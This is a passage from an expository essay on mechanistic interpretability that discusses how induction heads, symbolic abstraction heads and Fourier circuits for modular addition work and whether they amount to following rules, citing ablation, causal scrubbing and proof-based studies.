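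The best evidence on whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning comes from ablation, which Olsson and colleagues did only on small models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, ablation clearly showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. For large models, their claim rested mainly on correlations. Crosbie and Shutova later removed the small fraction of heads with the highest induction scores from larger models. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025), this cut the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks.

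These results all concern how much the heads matter, but a mechanism could be important for prediction and still handle common words better than rare ones.

### A score for behavior is not a mechanism

"Induction head" has two definitions, which people often confuse. The mechanical definition refers to the pair of heads described above. Researchers could check for this pair in small models by examining the weights, but this is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads there by their behavior. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Heads satisfy these conditions to varying degrees, so the definition has no sharp boundary.

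A head in a large model can pass this test without using the two-head mechanism. For example, it might compare several preceding tokens at once or rely on a longer chain of earlier heads.

Random tokens are a good test of whether a head can copy arbitrary sequences, because a table of common word pairs can't help when the pairs are random. But they are a poor guide to the head's main function in ordinary text. Random text has no grammar or topic, so repetition is almost the only useful pattern left, and a head that normally does something more complicated might only copy repeated text here. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit pass this test, although their role in that circuit is to influence later heads.

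Sabry and Belz studied whether a high induction score shows that a model needs its induction heads. They trained transformers with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and used the same amount of computation to train others on a mixture of text and copying exercises. Each exercise was a span of 20 random tokens followed by the same span. Exercises came before about half of the texts at the start of training, and this proportion fell steadily to zero.

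The exercises reliably increased induction-head activity, but they did not consistently make the models better at learning from examples. On standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models scored almost the same (24.3 for the best mixture and 24.2 for ordinary text). On simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the one trained only on ordinary text did best. Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 percent of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. This hurt performance more than removing random heads did, and the models that had seen no exercises had the largest relative drop. Sabry and Belz concluded that the exercises had spread induction over more heads, many of them redundant.

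A head's strong induction score is not enough to show that the model depends on that head. This is a reason to distrust the scores, but it is hardly an argument against counting circuits as rules, since a computer with three copies of a program can lose one without any change in its output.

They also gave some models exercises in which the span came back in reverse order, so that A B C D E was followed by E D C B A. Reversal is as much a rule over variables as repetition is, but the score for backward copying stayed near zero at every size. Even with training, what these transformers learned about copying forward didn't extend to copying backward, so an induction head may work on any tokens but only for one relation between them.

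### How much the simple mechanism explains

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the mechanism more strictly in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. For example, if the hypothesis is that only the current token determines a head's query, researchers compute the current token's contribution to the query from the real text and take the rest from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct and complete, the model should predict about as well as before.

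The Redwood team used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They evaluated its predictions after tokens for which induction tends to be helpful. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text, so these heads reduced the loss by 0.053. The figures below are the percentages of this difference that each hypothesis recovered, first for scrubbing only the queries, keys or values, and then for scrubbing all three.

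| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head mechanism | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also uses the average effect of other early heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also treats three early heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Also allows for unusual cases in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

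A model restricted to the simple mechanism keeps only 35 percent of the improvement in prediction that the heads provide. This seems to count against the claim that the heads follow a simple rule, but the figure doesn't measure how often they copy correctly. The heads could be following the rule through a different mechanism, following a different rule, or making exceptions, and there is some evidence for each.

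Much of the shortfall arose because the simple hypothesis omits a route by which the induction heads receive information. Several heads in the first layer attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a text, for example, one of them attends to all the instances of "Democratic". Each copy has the same vector at that stage, so these heads pass on the same information as they would by attending to the current token alone. The induction heads rely on this additional route, but what they receive is still the identity of A, so the discrepancy concerns how the information reaches them more than the rule they apply.

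The benefit of including the last three tokens suggests a somewhat different rule. Suppose a text contains "black cat sleeps", then "white cat runs", and then "white cat". Matching only on "cat" gives "sleeps" and "runs" equal scores. If a match on the current token adds 4 to the score and a match on the token before it adds 2, "runs" scores 6 and "sleeps" scores 4, which gives "runs" about seven times as much attention. The rule is now [X][A][B] … [X][A] → [B], with a preference for longer matches. The extra variable does not make the rule less abstract.

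The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token, and the exceptions depend on content. After "a", it tends to attend two tokens back, and in "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The team found other exceptions involving quotation marks, "an", "to" and full stops. The model is working normally in these cases, so "mark each token with its predecessor" is a soft rule in Horgan and Tienson's sense. Skipping an apostrophe is also the kind of sensible departure that Smolensky expected from networks, since an apostrophe is little help in predicting what comes next.

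These exceptions seem to have had a modest effect. A crude correction that only separated typical positions from unusual ones raised the total from 86 to 89 percent. But the correction left out many other cases, and all the hypotheses recovered less when the team included tokens for which induction is less useful. The two-head account is clearly incomplete even for a tiny model, which is a good reason not to assume it fully describes a large one.

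### Copying meanings

Some heads go beyond literal copying. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, all of which met the behavioral definition on random tokens. One of them mainly copied text verbatim. Another, given the same text in English, French and German, attended to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next, even where word order differed between the languages. The pattern becomes [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B.

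The third head matched categories. In a made-up text, each line followed one of four templates and ended with a number identifying that template. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also paired a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shared a word but followed a different template. On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention went to the right positions, compared with about 25 percent if it had been spread evenly over the earlier labels.

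Heads that match related tokens as well as identical ones cover more cases than literal copying does, but they depend more on content. Literal matching requires only that two tokens be identical, so it can apply to any token. To match "cat" with "chat", the model must have learned that the words are related. A head of this kind is closer to Hahn and Chater's nearest-neighbor method, and Olsson and colleagues describe the behavior as a "nearest neighbor" version of pattern completion.

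The rule might still hold if earlier layers convert words into vectors for their meanings and the head applies the same matching and copying to those vectors as it does to any others. Translation would then depend on content only because of the earlier layers. Olsson and colleagues similarly suggest that the heads copy literally when they work directly on tokens and more abstractly when they work on the output of earlier layers. The translation head's scores fit this idea to some extent. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, so it attends to the right place without strongly promoting the token it finds. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers finish the translation, but they did not trace this process, and their examples show that such heads exist without showing how they work.

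### A pattern that no token carries

The most thorough test of abstraction is in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, a task much like the one Marcus and his colleagues gave infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. In the ABA task, the examples might be "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe", and the right answer is "ks". In the ABB task, the last two items of each example match, so the right answer after "ks ixe" would be "ixe".

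The researchers picked the tokens at random and used different ones in each example. An ordinary induction head doesn't help with this, because "ks" and "ixe" have not occurred before. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help either. The model answered 95 percent of 2,000 prompts correctly.

Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention heads do the work:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the items within an example. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" and carries over its place in the example, ideally without carrying over the token itself. The result acts as a variable, A.
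- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example and predict which variable comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use the predicted variable to find the matching item in the incomplete example, and copy that token.

In programming terms, the variable is a pointer. It gives the location of the answer, and a separate step fetches whatever is stored there.

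To test this, Yang and colleagues used activation patching with an ingenious pair of prompts. One was the ABA prompt above. The other was an ABB prompt built from the same tokens, "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The correct answer to both is "ks", but it is A in one prompt and B in the other. Copying an activation that represents the token "ks" from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should therefore change nothing. Copying one that represents the variable should turn A into B, and the model should shift toward "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. If $\ell$ is a logit before patching and $\ell^*$ the same logit afterwards, the score is

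$$s = (\ell^*_{\text{ixe}} - \ell^*_{\text{ks}}) - (\ell_{\text{ixe}} - \ell_{\text{ks}}).$$

If "ks" leads by 5 before patching and by 4 afterwards, the score is 1.

The researchers found effects at the predicted places. Patching the last item of each example had an effect in early layers, and patching the end of the prompt had an effect in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two tokens, which had an effect in later layers. Only a small proportion of the heads had a reliable effect. The heads also attended mostly where predicted, and more sharply in the second example than in the first.

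Ablation supported the account too. As the researchers removed heads of any one kind, starting with the highest-scoring ones, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. The evidence that they are necessary is strong. By "sufficient" they meant only that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in the predicted way. Barez and colleagues' stricter definition requires the circuit to perform the task with everything else ablated, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

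The symbolic induction heads are different from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, the score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score for literal prefix matching. It had a correlation of 0.86 with a measure of how much a head contributes to "function vectors", which are representations of a task that a model forms from examples.

The researchers found the same three stages in the other Llama, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models they tested, all of which solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. Their small size alone may not explain this, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template if it trains on sequences built from such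 templates.

### How much of the token remains

The heads largely, but not entirely, abstract from content. Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads' outputs were more alike across prompts that shared a variable or across prompts that shared a token. They calculated how well the similarities correlated with each pattern, with 1 as a perfect correlation.

| Heads | Match with variables | Match with tokens |
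|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads mostly represent the variable, but their output retains a clear trace of the token. The symbolic induction heads retain a much weaker trace, which the researchers could still see in the pattern of similarities. An earlier version of the paper said the model probably implements only "an approximate version" of the proposed computations, but the final version leaves this open.

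A trace of the token refutes the rule only if later components respond to the difference, as with the two patterns for "slower than". Yang and colleagues trained a linear decoder to tell A from B using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts made from entirely different tokens. It was 98.6 percent accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 percent for symbolic induction heads. Part of each output therefore represents the variable in nearly the same way whatever the token is. However, the decoder shows only that this information is available, not that the retrieval heads use it and ignore the rest.

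Patching activations between prompts with no tokens in common is a better test, because any leftover trace would then be of the wrong token. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the same three stages in three model families and found that patches at the induction stage transfer between such prompts. Patching between prompts with different numbers of examples also raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent on prompts with only one example, and from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with none. This is good evidence that the later stages can use the variable without the original tokens.

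Wessel also found that the circuit works well before the model becomes accurate, and that individual heads contribute up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. The circuit thus applies its rule more strongly as evidence for the pattern accumulates, which even Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical view allows.

The model's mistakes also suggest that the abstraction is imperfect. When Llama answered incorrectly, the outputs of its symbolic induction heads correlated less with the variables (0.49, compared with 0.63 when it answered correctly). The difference for symbol abstraction heads was smaller (0.47 compared with 0.52). At least some errors therefore seem to come from within the circuit, and not only from other components outweighing it. This makes it harder to say that the circuit follows an exact rule and only the model's behavior is inexact.

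The mechanism is also much less general over relations than over tokens. Yang and colleagues tried two further tasks, one with letter sequences and one with synonyms and antonyms, and found the same three stages in both, though the heads were partly different. Scores for symbolic induction correlated at 0.54 between ABA and ABB, so the two patterns shared many heads. Between synonyms and antonyms the correlation was −0.63, so heads important for one relation tended to be unimportant for the other. A single mechanism may handle "same as the first item" for almost any token, but the model doesn't have one mechanism for finding and applying any relation.

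Accuracy also varied more on these tasks. Llama got 99 percent of the letter problems right when the change was to the next letter of the alphabet, but 82 percent when it was to the previous letter. The model seems to retrieve the original letter first and then use MLPs to change it. Changing the letter can't be independent of content in the way copying is, because the model has to have memorized that "l" comes after "k".

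An average accuracy of 95 percent on ABA and ABB could mean that the model makes occasional errors with every token, or that a small group of tokens causes nearly all the errors. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's small transformer, the errors were concentrated in colors. Random sampling shows that Llama's heads work for most of the vocabulary. To show that they work the same way for all of it, researchers would have to report results token by token, including rare tokens and punctuation, where the previous-token head in the Redwood model made its exceptions.

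## Whether Fourier circuits carry out modular addition exactly

Modular addition is a much better test than copying of whether a circuit follows a rule exactly or only comes close. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 (where 100 plus 20 makes 7) has only 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible inputs, and each has exactly one right answer. Researchers can therefore test the network on every input, which they can't do with an induction head because there are too many possible texts.

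### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, and the highest logit at the equals sign is its answer. For a modulus $p$, the procedure they found has three steps:

1. For a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, the network turns the input $a$ into $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$, and does the same for $b$. This places each number on a circle, where counting up by one means moving $k/p$ of a turn.
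2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to the identities
$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y,$$
which give the position of $a+b$ on the same circle. Since a full turn leads back to the same point, the network never has to subtract $p$.
3. The output matrices compare this position with that of every candidate answer $c$, and add up the results for all the frequencies:
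$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k=1$, the number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities combine these into (−0.22, 0.97), which is where 2 lies on the circle. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
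| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $k=1$ alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbors. The other two frequencies raise the scores of different wrong answers, so these effects cancel out in the total and the lead grows to 3.5. The scores are continuous, but choosing the highest one gives exactly 2, even if each total were off by as much as 1.7.

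A larger modulus makes several frequencies more important. With a modulus of 113 and a frequency of 14, a candidate 8 above the right answer scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With a frequency of 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, the candidate 8 above it scores 1.4, and the one 16 above it scores 2.6.

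### How well the formula fits

The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the pairs, or about 3,800, and it later answered nearly all the others correctly.

They compared the formula with the network at several points. The matrix that leads from the MLP units to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's size. Along these directions, the sine or cosine of the sum explains 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the MLP's output. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

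They then altered the network to see whether the parts that fit the formula were the parts that mattered. The table gives the loss after each change. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP units with wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove everything from the logits except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
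| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

The third, fourth and fifth of these changes made the network better, so the 5 percent of the variance that the formula doesn't explain is mostly noise rather than a second method of adding that the analysis missed. The formula also describes a slightly better network than the one Nanda and colleagues trained. The circuit isn't exact in the sense that every internal value matches the formula, but it is very nearly exact in the sense that the deviations are too small to change an answer. Its loss of 0.00000024 corresponds to giving wrong answers about one four-millionth of the probability.

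The voltages in a computer chip also deviate harmlessly, but the chip corrects them at every step. This network does not correct its small errors along the way and relies on choosing the highest score once, at the end. Randomly sampling the answer from the network's probabilities instead would produce wrong answers, though very rarely.

The circuit is less general than the formula. Its first step is a table with one row for each of the 113 numbers, and training happens to have arranged these rows on circles. How strongly a head attends to a number also depends on a table with 113 entries, which lie close to a wave. If a number had never appeared in training, nothing would have put its row in the right place, so the network would fail Marcus's test of extending a function to a new item. But the network can combine familiar numbers in new pairs, using one mechanism for all pairs after the table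 lookup, and this is the kind of generality that Davies required.

### How a table gave way to an algorithm

The network developed this algorithm during training. It fit its training pairs perfectly quite early but failed on all the others until much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

To see what was happening in between, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training. One was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, which shows how good the algorithm is on its own. The other was the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies, which shows how well the network can do without the algorithm. They found three stages:

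- **Memorization**, during the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The network learned its training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. Removing the frequencies did more and more harm, so the network was coming to rely on them, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed.
- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The network lost what it had memorized, and its performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

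Weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks all the weights, probably caused the change. The algorithm gets the same answers with smaller weights than memorizing the pairs does, so weight decay favors it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized.

McClelland and Patterson listed sudden acquisition as one of the marks of a rule. This network's behavior changed suddenly, but the mechanism behind it had been growing for thousands of passes. For most of that time, the network's answers to the training pairs depended on both a list of memorized sums and an algorithm for adding. The question of whether it was following the rule has a yes-or-no answer at pass 14,000, but not at pass 5,000.

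Training reliably produces a network that can add, but the frequencies it uses depend largely on chance. Four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights each ended up with three or four frequencies, which varied between networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained why, using a simpler network without attention. Each unit starts with all the frequencies present, and the one that is initially largest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest.

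### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in the architecture can lead to a different method. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. A network they trained to add modulo 59, with its attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight, appeared to use a method they called the pizza.

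The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This doesn't require multiplying the inputs, only something like an absolute value, which MLP units can easily provide. But not all midpoints are equally far from the center, and the score for one frequency becomes

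$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs, although only their sum should matter. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With $k=1$, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4, because 5 and 4 are neighbors on the circle and their midpoint is near the edge. For 6 + 3, it is only 0.22, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so the network has much weaker evidence for the same answer.

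The pizza method therefore follows only a soft rule when it uses a single frequency. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their network's embeddings, the network got 32.8 percent of all pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs. It got 91.4 percent right with three circles and 100 percent with six. The clock network needed only three circles to reach 100 percent.

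Adding more frequencies helps because different frequencies put different pairs on opposite sides of the circle. In the example modulo 7, the factors for 5 + 4 are 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and those for 6 + 3 are the same numbers in a different order. In both cases, the right answer therefore gets a total of 1.75 and no wrong answer gets more than 0.22, so several soft rules together produce exact answers. One can predict the exceptions to each of these rules from the difference $a-b$, whereas Horgan and Tienson thought that nobody could list the exceptions to a soft rule.

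Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to combine the two methods, and many that used neither. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met their fairly strict standard for arranging the numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or on a three-dimensional curve. Perfect accuracy on new pairs is therefore poor evidence that a network has the Fourier algorithm.

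### Many rough units and an exact sum

The clock and the pizza both leave open how the MLP does its part, since its units can only add up their inputs and replace negative results with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for the pizza. Let $\theta = 2\pi k/p$. Each unit that uses frequency $k$ has an angle $\phi$ of its own. Apart from the factor that depends on $a-b$, it contributes roughly

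$$\max\!\left(0, \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right)\cos(\theta c+2\phi)$$

to the score of candidate $c$. A single contribution of this kind is a poor guide to the answer. But if one adds up the contributions for every possible $\phi$ around the circle, the result is exactly $\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta(a+b-c))$, the score that the algorithm needs. The network has only 512 units, but their angles are spread fairly evenly, so it approximates the full sum in the way that a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error was between 3 and 5 percent for each frequency.

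They also found that the network largely compensates for the pizza's weakness. Most units respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, which adds a correction proportional to $-\cos(\theta(a-b))$. In the example modulo 7, this expression equals 0.90 for 6 + 3, where the main signal is weak, and −0.62 for 5 + 4, where it is strong. With these corrections, the clock's formula explains 98 percent of the variance in the network's scores and the pizza's formula explains 86 percent, even though the network's main mechanism is the pizza.

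He and colleagues described something similar in their simpler network as majority voting, in which the biases of many noisy units mostly cancel. Their analysis shows that the result is still "a flawed indicator function". A perfect one would give the right answer a positive score and all the others zero. An idealized MLP whose units square their inputs has this kind of flaw. It gives 2 points to $a+b$, but also 1 point each to $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets 2 points, while 3 (which is 5 + 5) and 1 (which is 4 + 4) get 1 each. Whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, some wrong answers get points, but the right answer still scores highest.

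Fourier circuits work partly in the way connectionists had in mind. As in Smolensky and Riley's network for Ohm's law, the outcome is the sum of many small influences, none of which is a step in a calculation. But their network could give wrong answers when its time was limited. In a Fourier circuit, the influences add up approximately to a known formula, and one can calculate how far the sum departs from it.

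### Whether the variants are one algorithm

If similar networks learn different methods for the same task, it is harder to say what rule they share. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

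A prime such as 113 doesn't break up into smaller moduli like this, but the network can do something similar. Each unit is active when the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, which are close together on the circle for that unit's frequency. Another frequency arranges the numbers differently and picks out a different set, and the right answer is the number that the sets have in common. McCracken and colleagues called this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, because the units respond to some members of a set more strongly than to others.

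They also proved that few frequencies are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their inequality guarantees that six randomly chosen frequencies will put the right answer more than 0.6 ahead of every other answer at least 95 percent of the time. Nanda and colleagues' networks used a similar number, three to five.

Most of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks, and examined what reaches the MLP units for a single frequency. In both networks, the points for all the input pairs filled a disc. If the clock network had already added the angles by then, its points would have lain on the edge of a circle. The researchers concluded that a pure clock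 could exist but doesn't arise naturally in training.

This corrects the second step of the original account, though the correction may be smaller than it seems. Nanda and colleagues had found that only two of the four attention heads multiplied waves together, each for one frequency, so the MLP must have carried out most of this step for the other three frequencies. The disagreement is about how the network gets from the waves for $a$ and $b$ to the wave for $a+b$, and hardly affects the first and last steps. McCracken and colleagues compared the variants to programs that search a graph in the same order but store its points differently. By that standard, these networks share a rule and differ in how they carry it out. By a stricter standard, they have different rules, and the networks themselves don't determine which standard is right.

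### Proving that a network is accurate

Checking all 12,769 input pairs determines whether a network adds correctly, but doesn't show that anyone understands how. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced a way to test that understanding. Researchers who know how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than trying every input. If their account leaves something out, the proof should be longer or the guarantee weaker.

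By this test, the Fourier circuit is partly understood. Yip and colleagues used their account of it to prove upper limits on the MLP's error without trying every pair of inputs. The limits ranged from 48 to 70 percent across frequencies, while the true errors were 3 to 5 percent. A limit below 100 percent shows that the account captures something, but these limits are much too loose to explain why the network never makes a mistake.

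Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained guarantees of accuracy for a related task. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, their networks had to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order. All 100 networks they trained were correct on every input. Their method guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, but guaranteed nothing for about half. They found that many of these networks departed from their account of how the networks work, for example by lacking some of the units it required. A single account of how networks do this task would therefore have been wrong about many of them, even though they all gave the same answers.

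Wu and colleagues also tested how much causal interventions can prove. Other researchers had used interventions to support an earlier account of these networks. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network they knew could not fit that account, and the results still supported the account. This suggests that ablation is better at refuting an account than at confirming one. The Fourier algorithm has more support than ablation alone would give it, because Nanda and colleagues also found the waves in the weights and showed that the network works at least as well when formulas replace its logits.

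Other proofs concern idealized networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that if the weights are exact cosines with random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for cosines and for square waves, which jump between two values. A network therefore doesn't need exact sine waves to add correctly.

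### Adding numbers that have names

All these networks receive their numbers directly, but in algebra people also add letters that stand for numbers, as in "$b$ is 17, so what is $b$ plus 19?" In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems like this, modulo 59. Each problem assigned numbers to a few of 12 letters and then asked for the sum of two numbers, two letters or one of each.

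The network finds the value of a letter with a modified induction head. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the letter before it, and the equals sign picks up the letters to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers marked with those letters and copies them. The MLP then adds them using Fourier features, and its input is almost the same whether the problem contained "3 + 4" or two letters that stood for 3 and 4. Exoo and colleagues also ran the adding part without the letter lookup on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and it made two mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.94 percent.

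The network therefore adds with a single mechanism however the numbers are presented, much as a program calls the same subroutine from different places. Sharing one mechanism also let it solve problems unlike any in its training. Exoo and colleagues had left about 30 percent of the pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was $c$ + 3 in any problem where $c$ was 1. The network got 99.4 percent of these right. It also got 99.6 percent right when a letter appeared in a position where that letter had never occurred in training.

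This is good evidence for an operation over variables in Marcus's sense, but the network was slow to treat all letters alike. It learned to add numbers first, then quickly learned to look up letters after about 5,300 training steps. Until about step 14,500, however, it failed completely on two-letter problems with $b$ second, because the equals sign did not attend to $b$ strongly enough. In another training run, the same thing happened with $k$ as the first letter. The adder was already general by then, but the lookup mechanism still depended on the letter.

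Fourier features also occur in language models not trained specifically to add. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12, even though it represents the months on a circle. It calculates the sum using waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suit ordinary decimal addition, and it uses the same 28 MLP units for all the tasks of this kind that they tested.

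*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes this circuit as "a truly general and reliable algorithm". The reuse of the same units across tasks is better evidence that the circuit is general than that it is reliable, because a flawed shared mechanism will produce errors in every task that uses it. Other accounts describe arithmetic in large models as a collection of rules of thumb, and these may also contribute to the answers even if some units are shared.

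### A rule stated in sines

Smolensky predicted that a complete, formal and precise account of a network would generally be tractable only at the level of its units. The Fourier circuit seems to be the best counterexample to this claim, because its algorithm is formal and short enough to teach in an afternoon. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a "clever algorithm". But the circuit also seems to be one of the best illustrations of Smolensky's claim, because the algorithm is about waves, which hardly anyone thinks about when adding.

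The rule that people would state for this task is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. This rule predicts the network's answers almost perfectly, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches them, so it is incomplete in just the way Smolensky expected. When the network adds 100 and 20, it doesn't first compute 120 and then subtract 113 to get 7, because 120 and 7 are the same point on every circle.

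One could reply that the waves are only a notation. A pocket calculator clearly adds, even though it does so using binary numbers and logic gates that most of its users know nothing about. Similarly, the point (−0.22, 0.97) in the example modulo 7 could be this network's code for 2. On this view, the network has the ordinary concept of a sum in an unfamiliar code, and it follows the rule stated in terms of sums.

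This reply works fairly well for the clock, where all pairs with the same sum lead to the same point. It works less well for the pizza, where 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 lead to different points, and the difference affects how far the right answer leads the others. Removing some of the frequencies causes errors on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circles. A tired or hurried person, by contrast, is more likely to go wrong when carrying a digit. The concepts of arithmetic don't explain why 6 + 3 should be harder for a network than 5 + 4, but the waves do. This illustrates Smolensky's point in comparing conceptual descriptions to classical mechanics.

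He expected that the precise account would have to be about units, and he was wrong, at least about this network. The Fourier account is about five frequencies, which dozens of units share, and it doesn't need to mention any particular unit. It is already precise without describing the units individually, since most of what it leaves out is noise that makes the network slightly worse. The most useful account of this network therefore lies at a level between the units and the concepts of the task, a possibility Pinker and Prince had left room for in their revisionist option.

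An account of how a model computes can use more than one level of description. When Llama works out which month is six months after August, its intermediate result is 14. A person counting months might also get 14, but Llama gets it by combining waves. An account in ordinary concepts can therefore be right about the order of the steps without explaining how the model carries out any of them.

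## How much behavior the indirect-object circuit covers

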